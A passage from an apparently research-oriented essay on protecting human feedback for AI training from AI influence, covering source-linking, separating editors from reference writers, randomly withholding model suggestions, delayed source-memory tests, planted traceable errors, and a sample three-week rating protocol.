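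The form is more useful if it asks raters to link to a source instead of recalling where they learned a claim. A rater who believes they learned about the two air streams at school will sincerely tick "earlier knowledge". If they have to look for a page that supports the claim, they may find one that refutes it, and a reviewer can check the page they link to. However, people who already believe a claim can read too much into a source, as some of Chanda's doctors may have done. Looking up every claim is also slow, so a developer might require it only for references and rubrics, where one mistake affects many scores. Some criteria, such as "the tone should be warm", may have no source to look up.

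### Keeping editors away from references

People who rework an idea are more likely to mistake it for their own, so developers could have one group edit a model's answers and another write the references and rubrics used to test it. The second group would work from documents, without having read the model's answers on those topics. A project with few staff could separate topics instead of people, so that someone who edits answers about flight writes references only about chemistry. If that is also impossible, everyone could write the references before any editing begins.

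The case for separate teams rests indirectly on the experiments in which students improved one another's ideas, and nobody has tested whether separate teams produce less contaminated references. Separation also wastes experience, because editors learn where a model tends to fail, and rubrics should cover those failures. An editor could suggest a topic to test ("check explanations of lift") without sharing the model's wording or a view of the right answer. This would still direct the reference writer's attention, but it wouldn't reveal the model's error.

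### Labels, warnings and payment

Labelling suggestions as AI-generated is a simple remedy, but it has weaker support. The label made almost no difference to how many suggestions Schroeder's raters accepted. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents* cites similar work by Gaube and colleagues, in which inaccurate advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

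A recent mammography study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. Four radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI or another radiologist. They corrected 19.1% of the first readers' errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist, and 13.6% when they didn't. Both figures combine AI and human first readers, so the gain doesn't come from AI labels alone. The radiologists had also read a page about the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes. A label may help people who know which mistakes to look for, but an "AI-generated" tag alone doesn't give raters that information.

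General warnings reduced carry-over in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, gave an unclear result in another, and did not reduce carry-over in opinions on social issues. Warnings are so easy to add that a developer might include one anyway, but shouldn't rely on it.

Payment for accuracy hardly reduced plagiarism in Stark's experiment, and a bonus made no difference to Beck's participants. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of payment. People gave fewer "I don't know" answers when they saw AI advice. Payment made them more willing to admit ignorance with or without the advice, but it did not reliably change how much the advice discouraged this. In one experiment, payment also improved their accuracy, but only when they had advice. Payment might therefore encourage raters to examine a suggestion in front of them, but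 it can't reward them for noticing a source they don't remember.

### How much exposure do raters need?

A developer could avoid most of these problems by never giving raters AI help. But independent judgments are useful only if they are better than chance. A rater who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions adds nothing to a vote. Buçinca's participants were right 42% of the time alone and 56% with the AI, and Everett's doctors also did better with help. As models' answers get harder to check, unaided raters will do worse than aided ones on more tasks.

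People and models could also judge separately and have their answers combined afterwards. Shi and colleagues estimated that, on their safety tasks, someone who always knew whether to trust the unaided raters or the AI would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. They also tested practical rules for combining the answers, across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate. Independent judgments therefore contain useful information about a model's errors, but developers don't yet know how to pick out the correct judgments.

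How much help raters should get depends on the item. If they can judge it well alone, a suggestion mostly adds risk. If they can't, they could see evidence before any verdict, since quotations without a verdict were the safest help in Jain's experiment. For items that are still too hard, the developer needs an expert or a test that doesn't rely on opinion, such as running the code. In every case, the developer can collect a small set of labels from raters who had no help and compare the other labels with them. Baumann's results suggest that even a hundred unassisted labels can be valuable if the raters are competent.

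### Withholding help at random

To measure how far AI help moves labels, the tool can decide by chance, for each item and rater, whether to display it. The developer then compares how often raters agree with the model in each case. Suppose that raters agree with it on 70% of 400 labels made with help and 55% of 400 made without. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.034

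The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 8 to 22 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the true effect could be about 50% smaller or larger than the estimate. Without help, raters would have disagreed with the model on 45% of items, so agreement would rise by 15 points if the help led them to agree in a third of those cases.

This calculation treats the 800 labels as independent. If 20 raters make 40 labels each, giving every rater help on half of their items is best, because strict and lenient raters then appear equally in both groups. If ten raters always had help and ten never did, even a small correlation of 0.05 between labels by the same person would widen the interval to about 4 to 26 points.

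Protocols have to randomize which items raters judge with AI, because raters don't choose at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists used the AI viewer for scans that the AI had already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of the two sets of readings would have mixed the AI's influence with the difficulty of the scans.

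A second look can also distort the result. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) points out that when radiologists assess a case first without AI and then with it, the change in their judgments combines the effect of the AI with that of seeing the case twice. If raters judge before getting help, those who get no help should also have a chance to reconsider.

Raters may also treat the absence of a suggestion as information. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI withheld some of its predictions, clinicians missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. Raters should know that suggestions are shown or withheld at random, regardless of the model's confidence.

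If a developer can't withhold help, a display threshold may give a rough estimate of its influence. Fogliato's tool flagged a finding only when the AI was at least 60% confident. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be similar, so a jump there in how often radiologists report them could be due to the flag. The estimated jump was 24 points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start. But it was 11 points among those who judged first and hardly changed their answers, so the size of the jump alone would exaggerate the flag's influence.

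Randomly withholding the model's suggestions shows how much they influence raters, but not whether raters misattribute them. The 15 points could come entirely from raters who knew that the suggestion was the model's and trusted it. The suggestions might also have made raters more accurate, which the developer can check only on items with known answers.

The method can also miss misattribution entirely. If all the raters have absorbed the same false claim from weeks of reading the model's answers, they will apply it to items both with and without help, and the two rates will be equal. To detect this contamination, the developer needs people who have never read the model's answers, or a test that traces particular claims over time.

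Removing AI help partway through a study can show whether its effect lasts. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, one group had AI help for 15 cases and none for the next 15. Raters could follow the same schedule, with a comparison group who never had help. If the first group still made the model's characteristic mistakes after the help ended, the model's influence would have lasted. But they might also still apply something correct that they had learned, and neither result would show where they thought their judgment came from.

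### Testing source memory after a week

To detect misattribution, a protocol must ask raters where content came from and check their answers against a record. The delayed test that Zindulka and colleagues gave to chatbot users is a good model.

A version for raters should differ only in showing each claim alone and in fresh wording, so that raters can't infer its origin from the style or recognize a sentence they wrote. Some claims would come from model answers that the rater had read, according to the log, some from the rater's own earlier writing, and some would be new. The rater would attribute each claim to a model's answer, a reference work, earlier knowledge, or their own reasoning, or say that they hadn't met it before.

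The new claims are needed as a baseline. Suppose raters say they already knew 30% of the model's claims, and say the same of 25% of new claims that are just as familiar to the public. Then most of the 30% are probably honest reports of prior knowledge, or guesses they would make about any plausible claim. Only the extra five percentage points are evidence that raters mistook what they read for what they already knew. A test before the project starts would be better because it could show which claims each rater already believed, but it would also expose raters to those claims.

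The test takes time, and it can't show whether misattributed claims reach the feedback data, because a rater might wrongly remember learning a claim in school but never write it in their feedback.

### Planting errors that can be traced

Planted errors can detect contamination. The developer invents a few false claims, puts them into some of the model answers that raters read, and looks for them in later work done without AI. A suitable claim might be that flamingos stand on one leg mainly to keep insects off the other. It is harmless, easy to recognise in someone else's words, and unlikely to occur to many people independently. The claim should not be too strange, though, since people in Tenpenny's experiments did not repeat made-up examples.

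Suppose there are ten such claims and 20 raters. Each rater reads five of the claims, chosen at random, and a week later writes short explanations on all ten topics. This produces 100 explanations by people who read the relevant claim and 100 by people who did not. If the claim appears in 12 of the first hundred and 3 of the second, exposure has raised the rate by about 9 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 16. The developer then asks the raters where each fact came from. Perhaps three of the 12 credit the model, so they reused its claim knowingly. The other nine name a different source, but the second group's results suggest that about three of them would probably have written the claim anyway. That leaves around six cases of misattribution in a hundred explanations.

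Raters have to do the writing before they take the source test, because questions about origins would make them wary. The developer must also keep every planted answer, and everything raters write about those topics, out of the training data.

Crime laboratories already plant test material in real work. According to CSAFE's *Surveying Practicing Firearms Examiners*, a forensic laboratory in Houston has added mock cases to its examiners' workload since 2015, aiming for a number equal to 5% of each section's output in the previous year. Examiners who know they are being tested may behave differently, so the laboratory doesn't tell them which cases are mock. These tests measure mistakes on the mock cases themselves, but a test for contamination must check whether a planted claim carries over into a different task.

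Deceiving raters, even harmlessly, creates obligations to them. Raters should agree beforehand to a project that may include deliberate errors, and none of those errors should concern medicine, law or real people. Afterwards, the developer should give raters a list of every planted claim with the correct explanation. The effect of a bare notice that the claims were false may not last, because in sleeper-effect experiments people came to believe a message more some time after such a notice. A reminder a few weeks later would take little effort, and raters should be able to correct anything they wrote in the meantime.

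### A protocol for a small project

Suppose a developer wants feedback on a model's science answers and can hire 24 people for three weeks. Four write reference answers and rubrics, and the other 20 each mark 40 answers as correct or incorrect, for a total of 800 labels. The last column of the table shows whether anyone has compared each step with an alternative, and in whom.

| When | Step | Evidence |
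|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | The four writers produce references and rubrics from documents, before reading any model answers | Untested; inferred from students who improved one another's ideas |
| Week 1 | They link each factual claim to a page they have checked | Untested; instructions to attend to sources tested elsewhere, with mixed results |
| Week 2 | The 20 raters mark each answer alone and state their confidence | Tested on people writing training data, with no reliable protection of their final answers; tested elsewhere, with mixed results |
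| Week 2 | On a random half of the items, the tool then shows a model's verdict and critique; on the rest, raters simply reconsider | Comparing labels with and without help tested on raters; this combination untested |
| Week 2 | A rater who hasn't seen the critique reviews any reversal of a confident judgment | Untested; proposed in forensic science |
| Weeks 1–3 | The tool saves everything it displays and every version of an answer | A simpler log of copying tested on people writing training data; it missed a third of the answers that used AI text |
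| Week 2 | Ten planted claims appear in extra practice answers, five for each rater | Planted errors tested on raters for immediate detection; as a way to trace later misattribution, untested |
| Week 3 | The 20 raters write ten short explanations without AI, then take the source test | Source test tested elsewhere, on people who wrote with a chatbot |
| Week 3 and later | The developer debriefs the raters, then reminds them of the corrections | Untested on raters |

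The developer would train the model on the final judgments and use the first ones to estimate how often the model is wrong. If the critiques raised agreement mainly on topics where the references show that the model was right, they are probably worth keeping. If they raised agreement on topics where the model was wrong, the developer could show raters evidence without a verdict, or drop the critiques on those topics.

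If the planted claims appeared no more often in the third week among raters who had read them than among those who hadn't, the developer could reasonably let graders write references, though 20 raters would be too few to rule out a small effect. If they appeared more often, the developer should keep the two jobs apart and use the log to check any references graders had written for other model claims. A project without the resources for all this could keep the first three steps and the random withholding, which need little more than a change to the order of work and the labelling tool.
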